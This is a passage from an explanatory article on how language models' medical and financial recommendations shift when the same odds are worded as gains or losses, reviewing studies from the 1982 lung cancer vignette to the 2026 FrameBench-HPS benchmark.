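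The comparison with physicians is also imprecise, because the participants in 1982 chose a treatment for themselves, while GPT-4 recommended one for somebody else. GPT-4's gap was larger than the physicians' but close to the 61 points that Macchi and Zulato found in their first group of students, so it may not be larger than other people's. GPT-4 recommended surgery only 12% of the time under mortality wording, but the other 88% of answers need not all have favoured radiation, since some may have listed the pros and cons without picking a treatment. In a later benchmark covering healthcare and finance, Zhang and colleagues found that framing mostly affected whether models committed to an answer at all.

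### What the personas add

GPT-4 was sensitive to the wording whatever specialty or level of experience the prompt assigned it, so the effect didn't depend on one particular prompt. It showed slightly more bias overall in the role of a family physician and slightly less as a geriatrician, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

The paired design also helps to rule out chance. Since 75% of personas recommended surgery under survival wording and 12% did under mortality wording, at least 63% must have recommended it only under survival wording. If the wording had no effect and GPT-4 recommended surgery at some fixed rate p, the expected share recommending it only under survival wording would be p × (1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

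But the 500 personas all come from one model given different opening paragraphs, so their mistakes are less independent than those of 500 clinicians, who have had different teachers and patients. Their near-uniform bias may only show that the biography had little effect on GPT-4's answers. Asking a model to imitate a doctor may also lead it to reproduce doctors' biases, in which case a patient who asks the same model a plain question might see a smaller effect. Comparing the personas with a prompt that assigns no role would show whether this happens.

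### What one vignette can prove

With 500 answers per version, the 63-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, assuming the answers are independent. This margin covers only the variation expected if Wang and Redelmeier asked GPT-4 the same question about the same lung cancer case again. Estimating the gap for other treatments, such as a hip replacement or chemotherapy, would require testing more cases rather than collecting more answers about this one.

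The case is also unusual because researchers chose it for having already misled people. GPT-4's training text very likely included discussion of it, as with the disease problem. The model's percentages don't match the human ones, so it wasn't simply reproducing them, but it may have learned to associate this choice with this reversal.

A single case also leaves the cause of the gap unclear. If the vignette kept the 1982 wording, which gives cumulative deaths, GPT-4 could have mistakenly added them up, as the students in Milan did. Rerunning it with Macchi and Zulato's "22 more" and "34 more" would test this with little effort. If the gap shrank to a few points, hospitals could be advised to write clearer mortality tables, but that wouldn't be enough if the gap stayed near 63 points.

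The experiment shows that a model widely used in 2024 could give very different surgical advice on the same facts. It doesn't establish how often that happened to patients, because Wang and Redelmeier used invented cases and nobody received treatment based on the recommendations.

The following year, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) tested whether a warning would reduce the biases. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, they gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases with and without a request to keep cognitive biases and other pitfalls in mind. With the warning, the answers were 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and none of the biases disappeared. A doctor might well have trusted these answers too much because they discussed the same errors they contained.

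### Reasoning models and the problem of uniform answers

Reasoning models, available to the public since September 2024, work through a case before answering, which could help them treat 10 deaths and 90 survivors out of 100 patients as the same result. A follow-up study, *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, gave ten medical scenarios to reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. One model reduced six of the ten biases, but it gave nearly the same recommendation every time, which the study calls intransigence.

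Four biases persisted across the models: the post hoc fallacy (assuming that what came first was the cause), decoy effects (where an inferior extra option changes the choice between the others), hindsight bias, and an excessive preference for a single explanation. Framing isn't on that list, so if the ten scenarios included it, as the 2024 scenarios did, it was presumably among the six biases that the best model mitigated. The study's summary doesn't report a framing gap for any of the models, so there is no figure to compare with GPT-4's 63 points.

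To measure intransigence, the study used Shannon entropy, which describes how unpredictable a set of answers is. If a model gives each possible recommendation with probability p, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the answer is always the same, to 1 bit, when the answers split evenly. A 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits. The next table shows the entropy for two invented models and for GPT-4's results from 2024, counting every answer as either surgery or not surgery.

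| Model | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Framing gap (points) | Entropy, survival wording | Entropy, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model that always recommends surgery | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented model that wavers | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12% | 63 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

Both invented models have a framing gap of zero and differ only in entropy. The entropy matters because a model that nearly always gives the same answer can be sensitive to wording and still show a small gap. In GPT-4, mortality wording lowered the rate of recommending surgery from 75% to 12%, a 22-fold drop in the odds (from 3 to about 0.14). If a model recommended surgery 99.9% of the time under survival wording, the same 22-fold drop would lower its rate only to about 97.8%, a framing gap of 2 points. Its recommendations could still shift as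 much as GPT-4's in a case where it was less certain.

Part of the improvement in the follow-up study may therefore come from models settling firmly on one answer rather than treating the two descriptions as equivalent. A study could distinguish these explanations by including close cases, where a model's recommendations split fairly evenly under one wording, and checking whether the other wording changes the split.

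### Is uniform advice an improvement?

If one treatment is clearly better, patients should all get the same advice, provided it is right. Variety has no value in itself. A model that chose between two treatments by tossing a coin for each patient would score a full bit of entropy, but its advice would not be useful. Similarly, a patient's operation should not depend on which doctor is on duty.

The better lung cancer treatment depends on the patient's goal. Suppose one patient wants most to see a grandchild born in ten months, and another wants the best chance of living five years. Radiation suits the first patient better because it leaves 77 of 100 patients alive after a year, against 68 for surgery. Surgery suits the second because it leaves 34 alive after five years, against 22 for radiation. A model that recommends surgery to both has no framing gap and no entropy, but it has given the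 first patient bad advice.

A model's recommendations should have low entropy when the same patient asks the same question again, but they should change when the patient's priorities change. The follow-up study's measure can't distinguish a model that has correctly settled on one answer from one that ignores the patient's priorities. Adding a sentence about the grandchild to the prompt would distinguish them. If the recommendation then moved to radiation under both the survival and mortality wordings, the uniform answers would be fairly reassuring.

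The models' answers differed significantly from those of the 2,507 physicians in all ten scenarios, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models disagreed with most physicians. If 60% of physicians recommend surgery and a model always does, the two differ by 40 points even though the model agrees with the majority. Physicians' opinions also aren't a reliable standard for correct answers, given how strongly framing affected them in 1982. The physicians' disagreement with one another does show that the scenarios were hard enough to divide competent doctors. In such cases, uniform advice from a model makes a second opinion less useful if the second doctor consults the same model.

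The evidence that reasoning reduces bias is mixed outside these ten scenarios. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with versions of the same models that reason at length, using 1,273 clinical cases from BiasMedQA, a public dataset that covers seven biases. Reasoning didn't consistently prevent bias in either model. The cases add misleading remarks to exam-style questions and don't swap survival figures for mortality figures, so the results are more relevant to whether reasoning reduces bias in general than to framing.

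### Newer models

GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro both date from 2023, and their makers have replaced them several times since. None of the studies described here tests survival and mortality figures on a model released in 2026. Related studies from that year test other changes in wording. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) varies how patients phrase their questions about a treatment, and Zhang and colleagues state the same probability as either the chance that a decision will turn out well or the chance that it won't. The 63-point gap comes from GPT-4 in one lung cancer case, so a hospital choosing a model in late 2026 can't assume that its model has the same gap or none at all.

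## Do investment recommendations change between gains and losses?

Models have often changed their choices when researchers described the same money as a loss instead of a gain. The size of the change varies widely between models, and in one study from October 2026 the models' choices shifted in the opposite direction from people's. The best-known test is a problem about a gift of money that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979.

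### The endowment problem

In the gain version, you receive $1,000, then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of winning $1,000. In the loss version, you receive $2,000, then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

| Version | Gift | Final amount, sure option | Final amount, gamble |
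|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $1,000 | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | 50% chance of $2,000, 50% chance of $1,000 |
| Loss | $2,000 | $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 | 50% chance of $1,000, 50% chance of $2,000 |

The final amounts are identical in both versions, so someone who cares only about how much money they end up with has no reason to choose differently. In prospect theory, people instead measure gains and losses from the amount they have after receiving the gift, so the same $1,500 is a gain in one version and a loss in the other.

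Unlike the two versions of the disease problem, these differ in more than wording, because the gifts are different. A person might feel that giving back $500 is worse than never having had it. That feeling is understandable but a poor basis for financial advice, since $1,500 buys the same things either way.

The sure option and the gamble also have the same average payoff, $1,500, so a risk-neutral person, who considers only the average, would be indifferent between them in both versions. This makes the problem a very sensitive test, because even a slight influence from the wording can determine the choice between equally valued options.

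### GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the endowment problem to twelve models from four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama). They collected 100 answers from each model in 2024, at a temperature of 0.5. They classed an answer as "rational" if the model took the sure option in both versions, and as "human-like" if it took the sure gain but gambled when the options were framed as losses. They also asked whether the model would accept a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. People often turn this bet down, although it gains $5 on average.

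The table gives the results for the four largest models and the number of questions about probability and evidence that each model answered correctly most of the time.

| Model | Release year | Reversed in the endowment problem | Turned down the $110/$100 bet | Belief questions mostly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 100% | 0% | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 100% | 66% | 8 of 10 |
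| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 100% | 88% | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 0% | 0% | 5 of 10 |

Three of the four models therefore had a framing gap of 100 points for the sure option, larger than any human gap in the disease and lung cancer problems. Llama 3 70B, the weakest of the four on questions with a correct answer, was the only one to choose consistently.

When two options are tied and the temperature is fairly low, a small lean towards one can produce the same answer every time, so a gap of 100 points doesn't necessarily mean that the wording had a powerful influence. Changing the sure amounts would show how strong the lean was. If GPT-4 still gambled when the sure loss was only $400, its sensitivity to the wording would cost its user $100 on average.

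Two details of the prompt also affect how far the result applies to advice. Bini and colleagues put both versions in one prompt and told the models to treat them as separate, so the models reversed their choices even though they had both versions to compare. A client would normally ask about only one. The prompt also asked for the choice first and a short explanation afterwards, so the models could not work out the final amounts before answering.

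### Better at odds, more human in their tastes

The endowment problem was one of sixteen questions in the study. Six were about preferences, such as whether to take $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and ten were about beliefs. One belief question was whether a large or a small hospital would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the small hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples.

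Newer and larger models answered belief questions more rationally but preference questions more like humans. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of the ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across the four model families, newer models were 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to answer belief questions rationally, and 27 points more likely to give human-like answers to preference questions.

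The evidence about size is weaker. Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers to preference questions, but the increase in human-like answers wasn't statistically significant. Bini and colleagues also treated GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although they had only an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size and none of GPT-4o's.

They suggest that human feedback during training moves a model's preferences closer to those of the people rating its answers, while more data and computing power help it find the correct answer to questions that have one. They didn't test either explanation. If the first is right, making a model better at probability won't make its recommendations more consistent. A brief instruction to act as a rational investor produced only a modest improvement.

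The study's most realistic test of preferences gave less clear results. Models were shown 1,000 charts of real share prices and asked how much of a 1,000-unit endowment to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. In all three families tested, the larger model was closer to this pattern than the smaller one. But the study's estimates add up to a positive effect only for Claude 3 Opus. The total is about zero for GPT-4 and slightly negative for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

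### Forty-eight models and a bond

In their January 2026 paper "Artificially Biased Intelligence", Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans tested far more models. According to LeCompte, in *AIs Only Human?*, they looked for 11 biases in 48 models, using 25 pairs of prompts for each bias, a total of 13,200 comparisons. Both prompts in a pair gave the same economic information, but one was neutral and the other was designed to trigger the bias, so the researchers could attribute a difference in the answers to the change in the prompt.

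*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026), an article from Auburn University, where Sirmans teaches, gives one of the pairs of prompts. One prompt described a bond with a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade status, the label that rating agencies give to bonds with a fairly low risk of default. The other gave the same bond a 10% chance of losing that status. The models were much more likely to recommend an investment after the positive wording. Newer models were less sensitive to framing but much more averse to losses. Schmitt gives no percentages for either result, so the framing gap can't be compared with GPT-4's.

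The studies tested different kinds of framing, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the improvement on framing and Bini and colleagues' finding that newer models were more human-like. The bond pair uses attribute framing, and subtracting 10% from 100% shows that the two prompts match. This is close to a belief question, the kind on which newer models improved in both studies. The endowment problem uses risky-choice framing, and recognising the match involves adding the gift to each outcome, a step that nothing in the question suggests. The studies agree on loss aversion, since two of the three 2024 models in the table usually turned down a favourable bet.

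An older example shows how strongly the word "loss" can affect a model's choice. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to choose between two stocks, A and B, and told it nothing about A. GPT-4o favoured B when the prompt said that B "makes a profit 70% of the time", but not when it said that B "makes a loss 30% of the time". These aren't strictly equivalent, because a stock can also break even. But when they varied the loss rate, GPT-4o preferred A at every rate above zero, apparently even at 1%. The test used a single question in which A always came first, so some of this may be a preference for the first option.

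### Framing, loss aversion and appetite for risk

A model that recommends a savings account over a share fund may be reacting to the wording, giving extra weight to losses, or preferring safety, and each of these tendencies needs a different test.

| Tendency | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Give the same outcomes as gains and then as losses | GPT-4 reversed in every answer to the endowment problem |
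| Loss aversion | Offer a bet that can either win or lose | Gemini 1.5 Pro turned down the $110/$100 bet in 88% of answers |
| Low appetite for risk | Keep the wording fixed and see how much risk the model accepts | Llama 3.1 gave more cautious answers than GPT-4o to an investor questionnaire |

GPT-4 was sensitive to the frame without showing any sign of loss aversion. It reversed its choice every time in the endowment problem but always accepted the bet. This fits prospect theory, which doesn't attribute the reversal to loss aversion.

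Loss aversion isn't always a mistake. A retired client who can't replace lost savings has good reason to turn down a favorable bet. But loss aversion can produce a framing effect if the wording determines what counts as a loss. Suppose the client has $10,000, and the model advises against a 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. If it recommends the same bet when the outcomes are described as final balances of $10,110 or $9,900, its earlier advice depended on the word "lose", because the client's circumstances haven't changed.

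A model's risk tolerance doesn't by itself create a framing gap, but a model that always recommends cautious investments will give poor advice to a client who isn't cautious. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models the questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to assess its customers. Each model answered 100 times as "an individual investor" with no further details. GPT-4o averaged 24.7 on risk tolerance, Gemini 1.5 Pro 20.0 and Llama 3.1 70B 19.7. Under Schwab's categories, GPT-4o would be a "moderately aggressive" investor and the other two "moderate". Clients who tell a chatbot nothing about themselves could therefore get different advice depending on which model they use.

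### Models that value gains and losses equally

Some studies find almost no asymmetry between gains and losses. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) gave seven models questions from a survey of 53 countries, ran 100 sessions per model and took the median answer to each question. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1.

| Question | Answer that matches the average payoff | Median of the seven models | Median of the 53 countries and seven models together |
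|---|---|---|---|
| Most you would pay for a 60% chance of winning $100 | $60 | $60 | $13.70 |
| Most you would pay to avoid a 60% chance of losing $100 | $60 | $60 | $34.20 |
| Smallest prize you would need to risk a 50% chance of losing $25 | $25 | $25 | $50 |

The combined figures mostly reflect people's answers, and people value avoiding the loss two and a half times as much as the chance of the gain. The models value the two equally. They also mostly accepted a possible loss of $25 in exchange for an equal chance of winning $25, while people in the typical country wanted a prize of about $50. Another question on loss aversion is uninformative because a wording error made both outcomes losses.

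These results are compatible with the reversals that Bini and colleagues found. Winning $100 and losing $100 are different events, so the survey doesn't test framing. It tests whether a model values gambles at their average payoff. In the endowment problem, both options have the same average payoff, so a model could price every gamble at its average and still choose between the options based on the wording. The form of the question probably matters too. Asking for a price in dollars encourages a model to multiply, even though the prompt said that no calculation was needed, whereas a choice between A and B doesn't require any arithmetic.

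*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) also found weaker loss aversion in models than in people, using four models and 24,000 combinations of investor and scenario. The models also showed almost no disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. But when the models were given investor profiles to imitate, their loss aversion rose to the human level or above. A bank that tests a model without an investor profile may therefore get a misleading result if its own service gives the model one.

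*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that framing shifted the risk preferences of seven models, including Qwen3-Instruct, in the opposite direction to people's. The average score was −0.34, where a positive score would have matched the human pattern. The loss aversion effect was also in the opposite direction in all seven models, but its size varied so much between questions that the study doesn't treat this result as established. The study used only five questions for each bias.

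A reversed effect is still a framing effect. One possible cause is that loss wording makes a model cautious, as it apparently did when GPT-4o chose stocks, so the model picks the sure loss where people would gamble. Testers who look only for the human pattern would miss this, and if they average results from models that lean in opposite directions, they might conclude that framing has no effect.

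### Good estimates, unsteady choices

A model can estimate the odds accurately and still let something irrelevant affect its choice. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested this in eight OpenAI models: the full and mini versions of GPT-4o, and the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

Each model played 100 games of six rounds. In every round it chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock was "good" in some games, with a 75% chance of paying $10, and "bad" in others, with a 25% chance. The model wasn't told which, but it saw the stock's result after each round and could update its estimate. Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and asked what memories the picture brought to mind. Zheng told the model in the instructions that the picture had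 nothing to do with the investment.

The share of rounds in which the models chose the stock rose by 16.8 percentage points when the pictures changed from negative to positive. Their estimates of the chance that the stock was good barely changed, and averaged 49% when the correct figure was 50%.

The correct estimate after n rounds, k of which paid $10, is:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

The chance p that the stock is good is 75% after one $10 payoff and 90% after two. The stock's average payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%. So an investor who wants the highest average payoff should keep buying the bond after one $10 payoff and switch to the stock after two.

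Such an investor would buy the stock in about 21% of rounds under this rule, but the models bought it in 46%. Some of the mismatch between their estimates and their choices may therefore be unrelated to the pictures. For example, a model that buys the stock whenever it is more likely good than bad would buy too often regardless of what it had just seen. In one of Zheng's examples, a model saw a picture of crying basketball players, chose the bond, and then put the chance of a good stock at 80%. The two investments are tied at exactly 80%, so choosing the bond did not contradict the model's estimate.

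The estimates may have been stable simply because more time and information came between the picture and the question, rather than because the models had steady beliefs that the pictures couldn't affect. In the main design, the model made its choice soon after seeing the picture but gave its estimate later, after seeing the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the estimate straight after the picture, the pictures affected the estimates too.

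The effect was much weaker in the newest models. Zheng's conference slides report an effect of 2.4 percentage points per step of positivity in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but about 0.3 points in the GPT-5.4 models.

A picture of a proposal doesn't describe the stock, so it isn't a gain or loss frame. The experiment is still relevant to framing because it separates what a model estimates from what it recommends. In Zheng's main experiment, a correct probability didn't guarantee that the recommendation stayed the same. A bank's assistant might therefore correctly convert "a 10% chance of a downgrade" into "a 90% chance of no downgrade" and still make different recommendations for the two.

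Additional training can have a similar effect. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented financial news. The copy trained on good news chose the stock in 59% of rounds, and the copy trained on bad news in 34%. Even restaurant reviews had an effect. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock in 51% of rounds, and the copy trained on negative reviews in 42%. A firm that trains a model on its own upbeat marketing material might therefore lead it to recommend riskier investments, even if the material never mentions investing.

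### From gambles to clients

Most of these experiments ask a model which gamble it prefers. An adviser has to say what someone else should do, usually without knowing the exact odds, and can ask questions or decline to make a recommendation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which also tests models with lotteries, warns that such choices may not predict what a model does in more realistic tasks. Keshavarz and colleagues' bond question is closer to advice because it asks for a recommendation about a recognisable product, but it still does not include a client.

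Models do change their answers when only the client's details change. In the questionnaire study, Cho and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as investors of different ages, and its average risk score fell from 29.9 for someone in their twenties to 19.9 for someone in their fifties. Wealth mattered even more, with Llama 3.1's score rising from 7.1 for an investor with below-average wealth to 30.8 for one with above-average wealth.

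When a model receives all of a client's details at once, as it would with a real client, most of them seem to have little effect on the portfolio it recommends. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to build each one a portfolio from 20 products. They varied age, income, savings and other details almost independently. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the portfolios from the client details and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

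Their measure of concentration adds up the squares of these contributions:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s is each detail's share of the total, and k is the number of details. The score is 0.1 if ten details matter equally and 1 if one detail decides everything. GPT-4o's stock recommendations scored 0.78. A single detail with 88% of the weight would contribute about 0.77 of that (0.88²).

The client's stated risk tolerance influenced the recommendations most. In most of the models it carried between 57% and 88% of the weight, while income carried very little. The models recommended shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. The full GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more evenly. Making the models search the web before answering reduced the concentration in some cases but increased it by 16% for GPT-4o's share recommendations.

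These weights depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each detail, and a human adviser would also pay close attention to risk tolerance. Ross and Lo acknowledge that there is no agreed correct portfolio for each client. But US rules on suitable advice require an adviser to consider the client's whole situation. A 60-year-old who needs the money next year shouldn't get the same portfolio as a 30-year-old who won't touch it for decades, even if both say "aggressive".

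This could make framing less or more important in real advice than in the laboratory. If a client's profile says "conservative", that word may affect the recommendation more than whether the risk is described as "an 80% chance of at least breaking even" or "a 20% chance of losing money". The models' reversals in the endowment problem might then disappear, because the options would no longer be so evenly matched that the choice depends on the wording.

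Many people who ask a chatbot about an investment don't state their risk tolerance. If a model infers it from loss wording, which is weak evidence, it could move most of the portfolio into bonds, because it gives risk tolerance so much weight. Ross and Lo's profiles all stated the client's risk tolerance, so they don't show how often this happens.

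## How often does advice change when a chance of success is restated as a chance of failure?

Across seven models, the advice changed in 32.4% of cases when a chance of success was restated as the equivalent chance of failure, though it almost never flipped between yes and no. The figure comes from FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark of high-stakes advice that Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026. In its prompts, the user describes a decision, gives one probability and asks what to do, which is closer to what people ask a chatbot than the gambles and the lung cancer case are.

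### What the models read

The benchmark has 240 invented scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each one appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, and each of those in a neutral, a gain and a loss wording, which makes 2,880 prompts (240 × 4 × 3). Here are a medical and a financial example at a 60% chance of success:

| The user is considering | Gain wording | Loss wording |
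|---|---|---|
| Starting a treatment that their doctor recommends for a chronic condition | "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome" | "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive health outcome" |
| Putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup | "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome" | "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome" |

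The neutral version gives the "estimated probability of a positive outcome" as 60%. This isn't very neutral because, like the gain wording, it mentions only the good outcome. Zhang and colleagues also publish no separate results for it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the gain wording makes models more likely to recommend an option or the loss wording makes them less likely to.

Every model had to reply with a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain, followed by scores from 1 to 5 for risk, actionability and confidence, and then a brief explanation. Each model received the prompts separately, so unlike the models in the endowment problem, it couldn't compare the two wordings.

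A category change is any difference between a model's recommendations in the gain and loss frames, such as answering "uncertain" to the startup question in the gain frame and "no" in the loss frame. A direct reversal is a category change between "yes" and "no".

### Results by model

Zhang and colleagues counted 2,153 category changes in 6,644 complete sets of answers (32.4%). Direct reversals occurred in about 42 sets (0.63%). The risk column below shows how much higher the model rated the risk, on average, under loss wording.

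| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Rise in rated risk (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, accounts for more than a quarter of all changes. The other six models changed their advice about 27% of the time on average, which is probably a better guide to models from 2025 and 2026. Even so, GPT-5 changed its advice more often than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, a type that has been fairly resistant to framing in gambles with stated payoffs, which give the model something to calculate.

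None of the seven is a current flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page, for instance, lists that model as a "previous" one.

Zhang and colleagues don't publish separate results for healthcare and finance. The 32.4% figure also covers questions about exams and workplace disputes. The published figures therefore wouldn't show whether medical questions were much more or less sensitive to framing than legal ones.

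### Which way the advice moved

When the wording went from gain to loss, most of the changed answers became less favourable to the action.

| Change from gain to loss wording | Number | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain to no | 1,301 | 60% |
| Yes to uncertain | 681 | 32% |
| No to uncertain, or uncertain to yes | about 129 | 6% |
| Yes to no, or no to yes | about 42 | 2% |

The top two rows add up to 92%. This is the usual direction for attribute framing.

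Zhang and colleagues describe this as a change in whether models commit to an answer, which can make it sound milder than it is. A patient who gets "uncertain" about a recommended treatment may go back to the doctor with questions, while one who gets "no" may not start it.

The paper doesn't report the share of yes answers in each frame, but its counts give a range for the framing gap. Loss wording removed 681 yes answers, plus up to 42 more if all the direct reversals went from yes to no. The drop would be smallest if all 42 went from no to yes and all 129 of the other favourable changes also ended in a yes. The share of yes answers therefore fell by between 8 and 11 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the share of no answers rose by between 17 and 20 points.

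The benchmark's framing gap of 8 to 11 points is far smaller than GPT-4's 63 points in the lung cancer case, but the two figures measure different things. The lung cancer figure comes from a single case, while the benchmark averages over hundreds of decisions at very different odds. Many of those decisions would get the same answer however a user worded them.

### The effect is largest when the odds are poor

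The models' risk scores moved much more when success was unlikely. In the table, a positive number means a higher score under loss wording.

| Chance of success | Chance of failure in the loss wording | Change in rated risk | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | +0.535 | +0.794 |
| 40% | 60% | +0.287 | +0.555 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.209 | +0.194 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.109 | −0.138 |

Loss wording raised the models' confidence scores when the odds were poor and lowered them slightly when the odds were good. It may have turned hesitant answers into a firm "no" at poor odds and some "yes" answers into "uncertain" at good odds. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues don't break the category changes down this way.

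The change in rated risk is roughly proportional to the chance of failure. Dividing the change by the chance gives 0.67, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.55, going down the table. We would see a proportional rise if models interpreted "will not lead to a positive outcome" as some degree of harm, because a higher chance of failure would then imply more harm. We would also see one if a large number beside a bad outcome made the models' ratings more cautious, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

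People with a low chance of success, such as patients considering an experimental treatment or investors considering a speculative share, have the most reason to worry about how that chance is worded.

### Did human readers notice?

A model's risk score is only a number it produces when asked, so Zhang and colleagues also had three annotators with computer science backgrounds rate the answers. Each annotator rated 140 pairs of answers, 20 from each model. They saw the scenario and the odds in neutral wording, but didn't know which model had written each answer or which frame the prompt had used.

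On a five-point scale, answers to loss wording scored higher for presenting the action as risky (3.51 against 3.24) and for being directive (3.55 against 3.23). An answer can be directive by telling the user not to act, so the higher directiveness score fits the shift from "uncertain" to "no". Scores for how certain the answers sounded barely differed (3.44 against 3.36), and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

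The annotators agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for risk, 0.48 for directiveness and 0.42 for certainty. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because an answer that repeats "a 40% chance that it will not" reveals its frame. The annotators weren't patients or investors with a decision to make, so their ratings show that the difference is visible in the text, but not that it would change what somebody does.

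Human ratings of risk correlated fairly well with the models' own risk scores (0.70), but human ratings of directiveness correlated only weakly with the models' actionability scores (0.31). The prompt did not define "actionability", so that score is hard to interpret.

### How much of this is ordinary variation?

The main benchmark collected one answer per prompt, so some of its 2,153 changes must be cases where the model would have given a different answer even to an identical prompt.

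Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that small rounding differences in the hardware can change one word, which can then change everything after it. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, found that GPT-4o-mini produced roughly seven different texts for every 30 identical runs at temperature 0. Nicholson counted any difference in wording, so many of those texts probably contained the same advice in different words. Zhang and colleagues also list a temperature of 0 for GPT-5, but according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

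To measure how much answers vary when the frame stays the same, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller check with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style without changing any facts or numbers, and ran every prompt three times. Answers to the same frame disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite frames disagreed in 34.3%.

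Subtracting one from the other leaves about 27 points, and there is a simple way to interpret that number. Let gₖ be the share of runs in which a model gives answer k (yes, no or uncertain) under gain wording, and lₖ the share under loss wording. Then, on average:

cross-frame disagreement − same-frame disagreement = ½ × Σ (gₖ − lₖ)²

The right-hand side is zero if the wording makes no difference, even if the model's answers vary from run to run. It is 1 if the model always gives one answer under gain wording and a different one under loss wording. Small shifts add little. If a model says yes in 70% of runs under gain wording and 50% under loss wording, the formula gives only 0.04. Because the three models rarely contradicted themselves under the same wording, most of the 27 points must come from cases where a model's consistent answer changed with the wording.

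Applying the same correction to the headline figure would reduce it from 32.4% to about 25%. This estimate is rough because the check covered only three of the seven models, not including GPT-5. But ordinary variation can't explain most of the effect. The check also included two remedies, and the better one reduced category changes to about the rate seen when the framing stayed the same.

Rewriting the templates in a conversational style made little difference overall. On the same 32 scenarios, the advice changed category in 36.8% of pairs with the original templates and 34.2% with the rewritten ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates for individual models varied much more between the two sets of templates.

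| Model | Main benchmark | Conversational check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 14.1% |

Claude looks less sensitive than Gemini in the main benchmark but more than twice as sensitive as Gemini in the check. The scenarios and the phrasing both changed, so either could have caused the reversal. A company choosing between these models shouldn't rely on either column.

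### Unstated stakes

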